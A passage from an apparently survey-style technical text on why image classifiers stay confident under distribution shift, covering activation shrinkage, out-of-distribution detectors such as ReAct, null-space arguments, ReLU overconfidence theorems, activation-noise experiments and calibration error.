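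Weaker signals could shrink a network's outputs even if the network has no special tendency towards the best guess it could make without seeing the image. These two explanations are hard to distinguish in a classifier, because equal logits give every class the same probability, which is also the best guess when the classes are equally common. Kang and colleagues therefore trained networks that output a mean and a standard deviation. The safest prediction made without seeing the image has a large standard deviation. The predicted standard deviation rose as the shift increased, which contradicts the idea that the outputs simply shrink.

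The constant guess can be useful if it corresponds to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues set up a task with a reward of 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. For a network that predicts the reward of each action on CIFAR-10, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise, this network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because "abstain" is never the correct label in its training data.

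These results are all averages over many images. They show a tendency towards the constant guess, but confidence could still be high on many individual images.

### A theorem for networks without offsets

Kang and colleagues also prove a version of the shrinking effect for deep networks of the form

f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W_1 x)),

with ReLU as σ, a single output and two classes. These networks are homogeneous, which means that multiplying every weight by a positive number α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. The proof assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, and training data that the network fits perfectly.

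Under these conditions, training a sufficiently deep and wide network leads to weight matrices that are close to rank one, so each layer amplifies essentially one direction. Let A_j be the projection onto that direction in layer j. If the activations of shifted images have an average length of at most ε after this projection, in any one layer, then

E|f(x)| ≲ C₀ (ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L+1)/L)).

C₀ limits how much all the layers together can stretch a vector, and C₂ is another constant. A companion result gives a lower limit on the average length of activations for training images.

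The theorem does not cover the ResNets in the experiments, which have offsets and normalisation layers. It also does not establish that fog or a pencil sketch moves activations away from the amplified direction. Kang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and their measurements support it.

The printed bound is also weak. With C₂ fixed, it approaches C₀(ε + 1) as the network gets deeper, because its second term approaches 1. But the inputs have a length of at most 1, so the output can't exceed C₀ anyway. An intermediate step of the proof contains a tighter expression that approaches zero with depth. If the constant is 1, this expression is 0.32 for 10 layers and 0.10 for 100, whereas the printed term is 1.05 and 1.005. So the proof seems to support the shrinking effect better than the theorem's final formula does.

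For the constant guess, Kang and colleagues add a single offset to the output. They prove that this offset is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training images closest to the boundary between the classes. The offset therefore matches the best constant guess only if the two classes appear in roughly the same proportions among these images as in the whole training set.

### Inputs that strengthen the signal

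Adversarial inputs do the opposite of what the shrinking account predicts. Kang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack, to alter the digits given to an MNIST classifier. The altered digits produced longer activations than clean ones in every layer measured, and the classifier's predictions were further from the constant guess. This is probably because the attack pushes the activations towards the directions that the weights amplify.

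The other exception matters more for natural shifts, because it involves an ordinary corruption. In a network that predicts age from a photograph of a face, Gaussian blur shortened the activations in an internal layer, while impulse noise lengthened them. As the noise increased, the predictions moved away from the best constant guess, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

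If they are right, the effect of a corruption depends on whether it destroys the patterns a network responds to or adds similar ones. Blur mostly destroys fine patterns, while noise can do either. Noise on a smooth object could look like fur and strengthen a classifier's features for a dog, although the experiment with faces did not test this. Noise does not always lengthen activations, since it weakened the signal in the ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10.

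### Strong responses to new-class inputs

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) builds on the observation that inputs from new classes can make a few units respond abnormally strongly. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this finding by comparing average activations in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The average is nearly the same for every unit on familiar images, but varies much more from unit to unit on unfamiliar ones, with sharp positive peaks.

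*ReAct* limits large activations by replacing every penultimate feature h_i with min(h_i, c). The threshold c can be, for example, the value that 90% of clean activations stay below. With c = 2, the features (0.5, 1.2, 9) become (0.5, 1.2, 2), so the third unit can no longer dominate the logits.

*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) limits how high and how low activations can go. Batch normalisation gives each channel a mean of β and a standard deviation of γ on the training images, so the method takes β − λγ to β + λγ as the typical range and moves any value outside it to the nearer end. If β is 1, γ is 0.5 and λ is 2, the range is 0 to 2, which contains about 95% of clean values if they are normally distributed. A smaller λ clips more of the extreme values from new-class inputs but also distorts more clean activations. If a ReLU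 follows directly, the lower limit matters only when it is above zero, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero anyway.

Yu and colleagues looked at whole blocks of layers and found that the direction of the change can reverse from one block to the next. They measured each channel by the length of its positive responses,

a_i = √(Σ_p max(F_i(p), 0)²),

and averaged a_i over the channels. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, new-class inputs often produced high values in the last block, which made them hard to separate from clean images, and low values in the block before it.

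In the earlier blocks, activation strength depended on how much detail the images contained. Photographs of house numbers, which are simple, produced weak activations in every block except the last. Detailed pictures of scenes produced stronger activations than clean images in the early blocks, which respond to edges, but these activations weakened in deeper blocks.

To see how much the strong last block affects the output, Yu and colleagues kept the direction of the final features but replaced their length with that of features from a better-behaved block. At a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, this reduced the share of new-class inputs accepted from 50.6% to 35.6%. In this network, the direction of the final features still differed between clean images and new-class inputs, but their length made the two harder to tell apart.

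The problem is not always in the last block. To choose a block automatically, Yu and colleagues cut training images into a 3-by-3 grid, shuffle the pieces, and pick the block whose response drops most. This method selected the second-to-last block for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but the last block for VGG-16 and MobileNetV3, two other convolutional networks.

They attribute the difference partly to the order of operations inside a block. In a standard ResNet, batch normalisation comes after the convolution and just before the shortcut addition. Dividing by a standard deviation from clean images can make an unusual response very large, and the addition then passes it on. When they trained a ResNet-18 with normalisation before the convolution, the share of new-class inputs that their own method accepted fell from 25.7% to 21.0%.

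### Do the findings contradict each other?

The three groups did not measure the same thing, as the table shows.

| Study | Images | Quantity | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Rotated, noisy or restyled images of known classes | Squared length of Wφ | Falls in later layers |
| *ReAct* | New-class inputs | Average of each penultimate feature | Much higher in a few units |
| Yu and colleagues | New-class inputs | Length of positive responses, averaged over channels | High in the last block, low in the one before |

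The choice of norm alone can determine whether activations appear to shrink or grow. Suppose a clean image produces the features (10, 0, 0, 0) and a drifted one produces (4, 4, 4, 4). The length falls from 10 to 8, while the average over channels rises from 2.5 to 4. The same drift is therefore shrinkage under a measure based on squared length and growth under one that averages over channels.

Pooling has a similar effect. In the last block of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, each channel has 16 positions, which the network averages to get a penultimate feature. A channel that is 1 everywhere and a channel that is 16 at one position and 0 elsewhere both average 1, so the output layer receives the same number, but their lengths are 4 and 16. *DAVIS* (2026) compares CIFAR-10 images with photographs of textures in a ResNet-18 and finds a consistently larger gap in each channel's maximum than in its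 average, which is evidence that such differences occur in practice.

Kang and colleagues also studied known classes, whereas the other two groups studied new ones. The shuffled images that Yu and colleagues use to choose a block come closest to connecting the two kinds of class. Yu and colleagues treat these images as stand-ins for new-class inputs, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still recognised most photographs shuffled this way in tests by Burgert and colleagues. The ResNet-18 responded similarly to shuffled images and detailed new-class inputs, more strongly in its early blocks and more weakly in its later ones.

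Yu and colleagues attribute the strong responses in a ResNet's last block to the position of batch normalisation, yet Kang and colleagues found weaker signals in ResNets of the standard design. The order of operations may allow strong responses without guaranteeing them. To settle this, someone would have to apply both measures to the same layers of one network, using corrupted images, sketches and new-class inputs.

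### Ranked activations and the effect of rectification

Averaging each unit over many images can hide peaks that occur in different units for different images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) avoids this by sorting each image's penultimate features by size before averaging. The resulting profile gives the typical size of the strongest feature, the second strongest and so on, regardless of which units they are.

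In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, new-class inputs give a flatter profile than clean images, because the strongest features are weaker and the weakest are stronger. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the profile is steeper instead. ResNet-18 also has a flatter profile for new-class inputs when it is trained on CIFAR-100 or on 200 ImageNet classes. Guglielmo and Masana conclude that the pattern depends more on the network than on the data.

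The flat profile can also explain how their result fits with the strong last block that Yu and colleagues found in a ResNet-18. A flatter set of features can have a higher average even though its largest values are lower, as in the example with four channels.

ResNets apply ReLU before the final averaging, so their penultimate features cannot be negative. Many newer networks do not rectify these features, and eight of the ten highly accurate ImageNet networks that Guglielmo and Masana list can have negative ones. In such a network, a feature of −5 may carry as much information as one of +5, so a low-ranked feature is not necessarily a weak response. If the features change from (5, −5) to (5, −1), their length falls from 7.1 to 5.1 and their sum rises from 0 to 4, but a measure that counts only positive responses does not change.

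Guglielmo and Masana report strong shifts in opposite directions at the two ends of the ranking for the unrectified ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, and for ViT-B/16. Methods that rely on ratios between sums of activations fail on these models because negative values can make a sum small or negative.

Their own method, Ranked Activation Shift, replaces the strongest feature of each image with the average strongest feature of clean images, the second strongest with the average second strongest, and so on. If these averages are 8, 3 and 1, the features (2, 5, 0) become (3, 8, 1). All feature vectors then contain the same numbers and can differ only in their order, so they have the same length and can differ only in direction.

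The table shows how well the energy score, log Σ_k exp(z_k), then separates clean images from new-class inputs. Each figure is the percent chance that a random clean image scores higher than a random new-class input, so guessing would give 50.

| Network and training data | Negative features possible? | Unchanged features | Clipped as in *ReAct* | Same profile for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | No | 90.0 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
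| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | No | 80.2 | 80.5 | 82.1 |
| ResNet-18, 200 ImageNet classes | No | 87.5 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | No | 84.0 | 87.2 | 86.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, ImageNet | Yes | 59.4 | 80.9 | 84.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Yes | 72.4 | 79.1 | 81.5 |

Among the ResNets, clipping helps most in the ResNet-50, where new-class inputs have stronger peaks. It makes little difference in the ResNet-18s, where the peaks are weaker. This fits the profiles and suggests that the observation behind *ReAct* holds for the ResNet-50 but not in general. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from theory in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In their framework, clipping high values suits noisier shifted data, while removing low values suits shifted features with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values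 are common.

Giving every image's feature vector the same length does not make new-class inputs harder to detect in any of these networks, so most of the useful information must lie in the direction of the features. The average energies support this. In the ResNet-50, clean images have an average energy of 17.2 and new-class inputs 12.3, although the new-class inputs have stronger peaks. Equalizing the lengths reduces this gap only from 4.9 to 4.4, so about 90% of it does not depend on length. In the three ResNet-18s, between 61% and 66% of the gap remains.

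*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the singular directions of the output weights to split the penultimate features into a part that strongly affects the logits and a part that hardly does. The second part is better than the full features at separating clean images from new-class inputs very unlike the training images. The features of such inputs apparently turn towards directions that have little effect on the logits, much as Kang and colleagues found for shifted images of known classes.

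Guglielmo and Masana also applied their replacement to CIFAR-10-C, where the images do belong to known classes. Accuracy hardly changed on average, which suggests that corrupted images are not misclassified mainly because their penultimate features have the wrong sizes. When they made the same replacement in all the residual blocks, accuracy improved strongly for some corruptions, such as reduced contrast, and fell for others. Restoring the sizes would be expected to help with reduced contrast, which mainly scales down the responses of edge filters.

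## How can the output stay confident after the activations have moved?

Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. If class k has the highest logit, its probability is

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(z_j − z_k)),

so activations can move a long way without lowering the confidence, as long as the gaps stay equally wide. The movement may lie in directions that the output layer ignores. It may widen the gaps, as happens when the input to a ReLU network grows without limit. Or it may disappear on the way, so that the last features resemble those of a clean image. All of this is mathematically possible, but there is little evidence on how often fog or a change of style brings it about.

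### Directions that the output layer ignores

The null space of ResNet-50's output layer, z = Wh + b, contains at least 1,048 of the 2,048 feature directions. If d is a displacement in this null space, then

W(h + d) + b = Wh + b,

and the confidence stays exactly the same however long d is. Raising all logits by the same amount also leaves the gaps unchanged, so the number of directions with no effect on the probabilities is at least 1,049.

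Consider a classifier with three features and two classes. The first feature is the logit for "golden retriever", the second is the logit for "Labrador", and the third affects neither. A clean image of a golden retriever has the features (4, 0, 0).

| Features | Distance from (4, 0, 0) | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 0 | Retriever | 0.982 |
| (4, 0, 10) | 10 | Retriever | 0.982 |
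| (14, 10, 0) | 14.1 | Retriever | 0.982 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | Retriever | 0.881 |
| (0, 4, 0) | 5.7 | Labrador | 0.982 |

The move to (4, 0, 10) is five times as long as the move to (2, 0, 0), but only the shorter move lowers the classifier's confidence. At (0, 4, 0), the classifier predicts the wrong class with the same confidence it had at the start.

A ViT-B/16 with 1,000 classes has only 768 features, so its output layer may have no exact null space, but some feature directions can still have little effect on the logits. If W shrinks one direction by a factor of 100, moving 10 units along it changes the logit vector by only 0.1 units. The same transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 has ten logits, so its output layer has a null space of at least 758 dimensions, and movement within that space doesn't change the logits.

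If the classifier reads only the class token, the patch vectors that leave the last layer don't affect its output. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) changed these vectors for 1,024 bird photographs, and the logits stayed exactly the same.

A large null space can explain why confidence survives only if the corruption moves the features almost entirely within it. If fog moved ResNet-50's features in a random direction, about 51% of the squared length of the displacement would fall in the null space on average. The remaining component, about 70% as long as the full displacement, could still change the logits. Movement within the null space is also limited because ResNet-50's features cannot be negative, so a displacement that lowers some features must stop when one of them reaches zero.

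An ignored direction may still involve features that the output layer uses, as long as their contributions cancel for every class at once.

### A detector based on the null space

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a test for unusual inputs. They measure how much of an activation lies in the directions that the next layer uses:

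s(h) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖, with P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W.

In the three-feature example, the classifier gives the same output for (4, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 10), but the score s is 1 for the first and 0.37 for the second.

They also extend the argument to whole networks. They argue that if an input z on its own produces a hidden activation in the null space of a later layer, adding z to any image leaves the output unchanged. This is not true in general, because a ReLU network's activation for the sum of two images is not always the sum of their separate activations. For example, if a single ReLU unit receives the input directly, z = −1 gives an activation of 0, which every weight matrix maps to zero. Yet adding z to an input of 1 changes the activation from 1 to 0. Instead, the difference between the activations of the original and altered images has to lie in the null space.

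The argument does hold for noise in the null space of the first layer. Cook and colleagues show a picture with heavy noise of this kind that a network cannot distinguish from the original. But such noise need not exist for every network. ResNet-50's first layer turns 150,528 pixel values into 802,816 numbers, so the dimensions alone do not guarantee a null space.

Cook and colleagues added s to the training loss of a small network with one hidden layer. Its inputs were features from a larger network trained on CIFAR-10. They treated between two and nine of the ten classes as known and used the others as new-class inputs. The extra term hardly affected accuracy. With five known classes, the score beat several dedicated outlier detectors but did worse than nearest-neighbour distance and two other methods.

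This is limited evidence about null spaces in ordinary classifiers. The larger network had already been trained on all ten classes, so its features were learned partly from the "new" ones. The published method is also inconsistent, because adding s to the loss would lower s for training images, but the test flags images with a low s as outliers. Cook and colleagues also did not test corruptions, so they did not measure how much of the drift from fog or noise lies in the null space.

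### Certainty far from the training images

Large activations can also make a classifier more confident. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up an input far enough almost always makes a ReLU network nearly certain of its prediction.

Their theorem covers networks made of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU, average or max pooling, and a linear output layer. Batch normalisation fits in as well, since at test time it only applies a fixed scale and shift. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region r, the logits are

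f(x) = V_r x + a_r.

Suppose that no matrix V_r has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x there is a class k such that

exp(f_k(αx)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(αx)) → 1 as α → ∞.

In the proof, the point αx moves away from the origin along a straight line as α grows. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to one it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. There, the logit of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V_r and ⟨v_k, x⟩ is its dot product with x. The logit of the class with the largest dot product therefore increases relative to every other logit at a constant rate, without limit.

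"Almost every" excludes rare inputs for which two classes tie for the fastest growth. If two rows were identical, the logits of those two classes would differ by a constant throughout a region. Hein and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a trained network unless its output is constant in that region. The output could be constant if every ReLU in a layer produced zero, leaving only the offsets to determine it.

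Suppose the retriever's logit is 0.3α + 1 and the Labrador's is 0.1α + 2. At α = 1, the classifier chooses the Labrador with 69% confidence. At α = 5, the two are tied at 50%, and at α = 50, the classifier chooses the retriever with 99.99% confidence. Confidence falls until α = 5, where the predicted class changes, and then rises.

Temperature scaling, a common way to reduce overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant T. The effect still occurs, but at a larger α. With T = 10, confidence reaches the same 99.99% at α = 455 instead of 50.

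A radial basis function network, by contrast, becomes less confident far from its training data. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training example x_l. Far from the data, all these terms approach zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues calculate the distance needed. With ten classes, γ = 1 and a bound of 10 on the total difference between the weights of any two classes, every probability lies between 9% and 11% once the nearest training example is about 2.2 units away.

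### Why pixel limits and transformer layers matter

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far a photograph can be scaled. If its brightest value is 0.8, the largest possible factor is 1.25. The theorem does not specify how large the factor α has to be, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

They therefore measured how much pictures of random noise had to be scaled up before the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on the MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. They then clipped the scaled pictures to the valid pixel range. Under ordinary training, at least 98.7% of the clipped pictures still produced a confidence above 95%.

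So a network can give a nearly certain output without good reason, even when the picture's pixel values are valid. But at a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to their maximum, which leaves a mostly white picture with scattered darker or coloured specks. This looks nothing like a foggy or blurred photograph.

Transformers fall outside the theorem because their attention layers multiply activations by one another, so the logits are not linear within regions. Layer normalisation also prevents unlimited growth, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. Everything computed after a layer normalisation step stays bounded. Batch normalisation does not guarantee this, because its stored statistics do not adapt to an unusually large input.

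A bound on the logits can still allow very high confidence. Before the learned scale and shift, a layer-normalised vector of 768 numbers has a length of at most √768, or about 27.7. If the output weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can reach 27.7. In a two-class model, that gap would put the confidence within about a trillionth of 100%.

### How this fits with falling confidence

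Kang and colleagues found that predictions tend to move towards a constant guess as images shift further from the training data. This is compatible with the theorem, which applies to inputs that grow in length while their direction stays fixed, because a corruption changes the direction and keeps the pixel values within bounds.

In a ReLU network without offsets, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same number. Suppose a clean image has a logit gap of 5 between two classes, and its corrupted copy has a gap of 0.5. If these are the only two classes, the confidence falls from 99.3% to 62%. Multiplying the corrupted image by 10 would bring the confidence back to 99.3%, but the pixel values would exceed their allowed range.

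Hein and colleagues also measured average confidence on unscaled images. The table shows their results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. All the inputs except the CIFAR-10 test images are new-class inputs or noise. The last two columns are for networks also trained to give every class the same probability on noise. One was trained on ordinary noise, and the other on noise altered at each step to make the network as confident as possible.

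| Input | Ordinary training (%) | With noise (%) | With altered noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |

With ordinary training, confidence is lower on unfamiliar inputs than on clean images, but still far above the 10% that an even guess would give. Training on noise removes nearly all the confidence on noise and much of it on house numbers, but makes no difference on CIFAR-100 images. It seems to help only on inputs that resemble the added noise in some way, so there is little reason to expect it to fix confident errors on sketches or blurred photographs.

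The theorem also applies to the networks trained on noise, because they are still ReLU networks. Training on altered noise raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

### An extra class for distant inputs

Rashid and colleagues prevent the limit by adding a class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit uses the squares of the features:

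z_extra = Σ_i u_i h_i² + b_extra, with every u_i > 0.

The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, so the extra class's logit, a sum of squares, eventually overtakes them. Rashid and colleagues prove that no original class can then approach a probability of 1 as the input is scaled up. For ReLU networks, under mild conditions, the extra class eventually has the highest probability for almost every input.

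In the three-feature example, let every u_i be 0.05 and the offset −5. The clean retriever at (4, 0, 0) has an extra logit of −4.2, which hardly affects its confidence. At (40, 0, 0), the retriever's logit is 40 but the extra one is 75. The squared terms also raise the extra logit when the third feature moves away from zero, which has no effect on the original logits. At (4, 0, 10) the confidence in "retriever" falls from 98.2% to 94.4%, and at (4, 0, 20) the extra class has the highest logit.

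But the extra class does not help with the wrong answer at (0, 4, 0), because the features there are as long as the clean ones and the extra logit is again −4.2. A sum of squares also cannot detect features that have only become shorter.

In practice, the extra class is also trained on 300,000 unrelated images. The next table shows the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that four methods accept on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with each threshold set to accept 95% of clean images. The scaled noise is 10,000 times normal size, and its column applies to both networks. The other two columns are averages over test sets with valid pixel values, including noise and pictures from other collections.

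| Method | Scaled noise | Other inputs, CIFAR-10 | Other inputs, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0 | 51.1 | 77.2 |
| Normal distributions fitted to the features | 0.0 | 38.0 | 66.0 |
| Extra class, ordinary logit | 20.0 | 5.7 | 27.5 |
| Extra class, squared features | 0.0 | 6.0 | 25.9 |

The squared features completely solve the problem with scaled noise. On the other inputs, an ordinary extra class does about equally well, so the benefit there probably comes from the 300,000 training images rather than from the squared features.

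Corrupted images are a harder case for this remedy because they still belong to one of the original classes. If fog makes a retriever look unfamiliar, the extra class may take probability away from the right answer. Rashid and colleagues therefore measured the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on CIFAR-10-C. As severity increased, the error grew most for the ordinary network, followed by networks with an ordinary extra class and those fine-tuned with an energy-based loss. The squared version did better when added to an already trained network. The method with the best results uses no extra class and trains the network to give all classes equal probability on unrelated images.

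### Feature collapse

Confidence can also persist through feature collapse, in which an unusual input produces different activations from a clean image in earlier layers but ends up with much the same features. Unlike the null-space case, where the features move without affecting the output, a collapse leaves little movement in the features to detect.

Suppose an early layer gives a clean image of a retriever the activation (4, 0, 0) and a noisy copy (4, 0, 10). The next layer passes on the first two numbers and computes a third as ReLU(0.1 × a₃ − 2), where a₃ is the third number it receives. This is ReLU(−2) for the clean image and ReLU(−1) for the noisy one, and both equal 0. Both images now have the features (4, 0, 0), so no distance measured at this layer or later can separate them, even though they were 10 units apart one layer earlier.

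A network that continuously maps 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 features must give some different pictures the same features. Some of this collapse is useful, because the output layer should receive similar features for all retrievers, whatever their pose. Cross-entropy training rewards the network for separating the classes, not for preserving everything unusual about a picture.

Collapse can help or hurt when the input is a corrupted image of a known class, depending on where the features land. If a blurred retriever's features land among those of clean retrievers, the network has handled the blur correctly and its confidence is justified. If they land among those of Labradors, as at (0, 4, 0), the network is confident but wrong. An input from a new class is misclassified whichever cluster it lands in.

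The table above offers weak evidence of collapse. Fitting normal distributions to the features rejects all the scaled noise but accepts 38% of the other unfamiliar inputs for CIFAR-10 and 66% for CIFAR-100. Many of the accepted inputs may therefore have features close to those of clean inputs. A poor fit could also explain these acceptance rates, since real features often do not follow a normal distribution.

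Collapse does not seem to explain most errors under strong noise, at least in the transformer that Athreya and Rosen tested. Few of the images it misclassified lay in a cluster dominated by another class. The result might differ for other corruptions.

A direct test would compare each corrupted image's activations with those of its clean original and its nearest clean neighbours at every layer. If collapse occurs, the displacement would be clearly unusual in the middle of the network and ordinary at the end. A shrinking distance alone would not be enough to show collapse, because the scale of the activations can change between layers.

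### Adding noise to the activations

To see how a trained network responds when its activations move, Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, leave the picture and the weights alone and add random noise after every activation function:

ã_l = φ(z_l) + σξ_l.

Here z_l is the input to the activation function φ in layer l, ξ_l is Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. They run each picture through the network 1,000 times with fresh noise (100 times for ImageNet) and count how often each class gets the highest score.

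With weak noise, the predicted class still depends on the picture. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a typical photograph of a horse kept its predicted class in most runs even at σ = 0.2, while predictions for an unusual horse switched to "bird" or "airplane" at lower noise. Ren and colleagues define a picture's escape noise as the smallest σ at which the model predicts its original class in no more than half of the runs.

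During training, average confidence on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images increased steadily, while average escape noise stayed nearly constant. If high confidence meant that activations could move further before the prediction changed, escape noise should have risen too.

In the three-feature example, doubling the output weights raises the confidence at (2, 0, 0) from 0.881 to 0.982, but the boundary between the classes stays where the first two features are equal. The features must move just as far to cross it, so the classifier is more confident but no more stable. High confidence after a corruption is therefore weak evidence that the features are still far from a boundary.

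With very strong noise, the picture no longer matters. Ren and colleagues prove for ReLU networks that the logits take the form

s(x) = σg + e(x),

where g depends on the noise and the weights but not on the picture, and e(x) stays bounded. Suppose the largest entry of g leads the next by δ, and no entry of e(x) is larger than C in size. Once σ exceeds 2C/δ, every picture gets the same class for that draw of noise. With C = 10 and δ = 0.5, this happens above σ = 40.

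The same formula also gives a lower bound on confidence, which Ren and colleagues did not measure. The gap between the top two logits is at least σδ − 2C, so it grows without limit as σ increases, much as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. At σ = 60 in this example, the gap is at least 10, and with ten classes the confidence is above 99.9%. Each run can then produce a confidence near 100% even if different runs produce different classes. In tests on CIFAR-100, predictions under strong activation noise were spread over many classes, whereas strong pixel noise made the networks predict mostly one class.

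The proof does not cover layer normalisation, and transformers may respond differently. Ren and colleagues also tested networks with a backdoor, a hidden rule planted during training that makes the network predict a target class when the input contains a chosen pattern. Under strong activation noise, the convolutional networks predicted the target class in the vast majority of runs. In DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, predictions first concentrated on that class and then spread out again as the noise increased.

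Natural corruptions cannot move activations as freely as random activation noise can. A small change ε in the pixels moves a layer's activations by approximately Jε, where J is the matrix of derivatives of those activations with respect to the pixels. Random noise can move the activations in directions that J never produces. Experiments with such noise therefore show how the later layers respond to a displacement, but fog or a sketch may not produce displacements of that kind.

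### Cancellation between channels under noise and blur

Shu, an independent researcher, examined whether the contributions of different channels cancel in the output layer. The main test used a ResNet-18 trained on the Oxford-IIIT Pets photographs of cats and dogs. Shu made small changes to either the background or the animal, then computed how much each of the 512 final channels changed the logit of the class predicted for the clean image. Let U₊ be the total change from channels with positive weights for that class, and U₋ the total from those with negative weights. The ratio

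R = (U₊ + U₋)² / (U₊² + U₋²)

is below 1 if the two groups partly cancel and above 1 if they reinforce each other. With U₊ = 3 and U₋ = −2, R is 0.08. With U₊ = 3 and U₋ = 2, it is 1.92. For each image, Shu summed the top and bottom of the fraction over four changes before dividing.

On 444 clean photographs, R averaged 0.91 for changes to the background and 1.09 for changes to the animal. The cancellation for background changes is mild, and 178 of the photographs had a background ratio of 1 or higher. The cancellation also depends on how the channels are grouped. When Shu treated all 512 channels separately, the corresponding background ratio was 9.3, which means strong reinforcement overall. Sorting channels by the sign of their weights favours cancellation, because if all channels respond more strongly at once, the two groups push the logit in opposite directions.

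Shu then repeated the measurements after adding Gaussian noise or blur to the photographs. The background effect in the table is the average squared change in the logit, (U₊ + U₋)².

| Photographs | Accuracy (%) | R, animal | R, background | Background effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.6 | 1.089 | 0.906 | 0.00351 |
| Strongest noise | 34.7 | 0.777 | 0.593 | 0.00150 |
| Strongest blur | 25.9 | 0.897 | 0.619 | 0.00559 |

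Both noise and blur strengthened the cancellation of background changes, although Shu had expected corruption to weaken it. A separate set of 128 photographs gave the same result. About 83% of the fall in R came from the two groups' responses becoming more strongly opposed, and the rest from their becoming more equal in size.

Stronger cancellation did not always make the logit more stable. Under blur, the typical effect of a background change was about 26% larger than on clean photographs, because the separate contributions grew by more than the extra cancellation removed. Under noise, the effect was about 35% smaller. A low R alone therefore cannot explain why a logit, or the confidence, stays stable.

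The architecture also makes a large difference. Using bird photographs, Shu moved an intermediate layer's activations in a direction derived from background changes, then used a similar ratio to compare the routes by which this movement could reach the output. The ratio was 1.75 in ResNet-50, where the routes reinforced each other, and 0.28 in ViT-B/16, where they largely cancelled out. Random directions also gave 0.28 in ViT-B/16, so the transformer does not seem to filter out backgrounds in particular.

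Whether units help to cancel a movement may also depend on which two classes are being compared. In one test on ViT-B/16, Shu made 384 units respond 10% less to a background change. On average, the background then had more influence on the choice between two bird species and less on the choice between two others. The shifts were only about 0.0001 to 0.0002 logits, but they came from the same units in the same run.

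These experiments measure the response to small changes in photographs that are already noisy or blurred. They do not measure whether the drift caused by the noise or blur itself cancels, and Shu gives no confidence figures for the corrupted photographs. The experiments also use the logit of the class predicted for the clean photograph, but 64% of the photographs with the strongest noise and 75% of those with the strongest blur were assigned to another class. Testing whether cancellation keeps the output confident would require splitting the displacement between clean and corrupted features in the same way, for the logits of the classes that compete after the corruption.

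## How often does confidence persist under shift?

Corruption usually lowers a classifier's average confidence, but by less than it lowers accuracy. Some recent networks are so underconfident on clean photographs that this difference brings their confidence closer to their accuracy. Researchers know much less about how often a network gives a wrong answer with nearly full confidence, because they mostly publish averages.

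"Confidence persists" can mean that average confidence stays at its clean level, that it falls more slowly than accuracy, or that many individual errors come with high confidence. Suppose fog lowers a network's accuracy from 80% to 50% and its average confidence from 80% to 60%. The network now overestimates its accuracy by 10 points, even though its confidence has fallen. These averages do not determine how many errors come with high confidence. If every foggy photograph gets a confidence of 60%, no errors do. If half of the photographs get 99% and the rest 21%, and the network is right on 80% of the confident half and 20% of the rest, the averages are the same but 10% of all photographs are errors made with 99% confidence.

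### What calibration error measures

Most studies report the calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) |acc_m − conf_m|,

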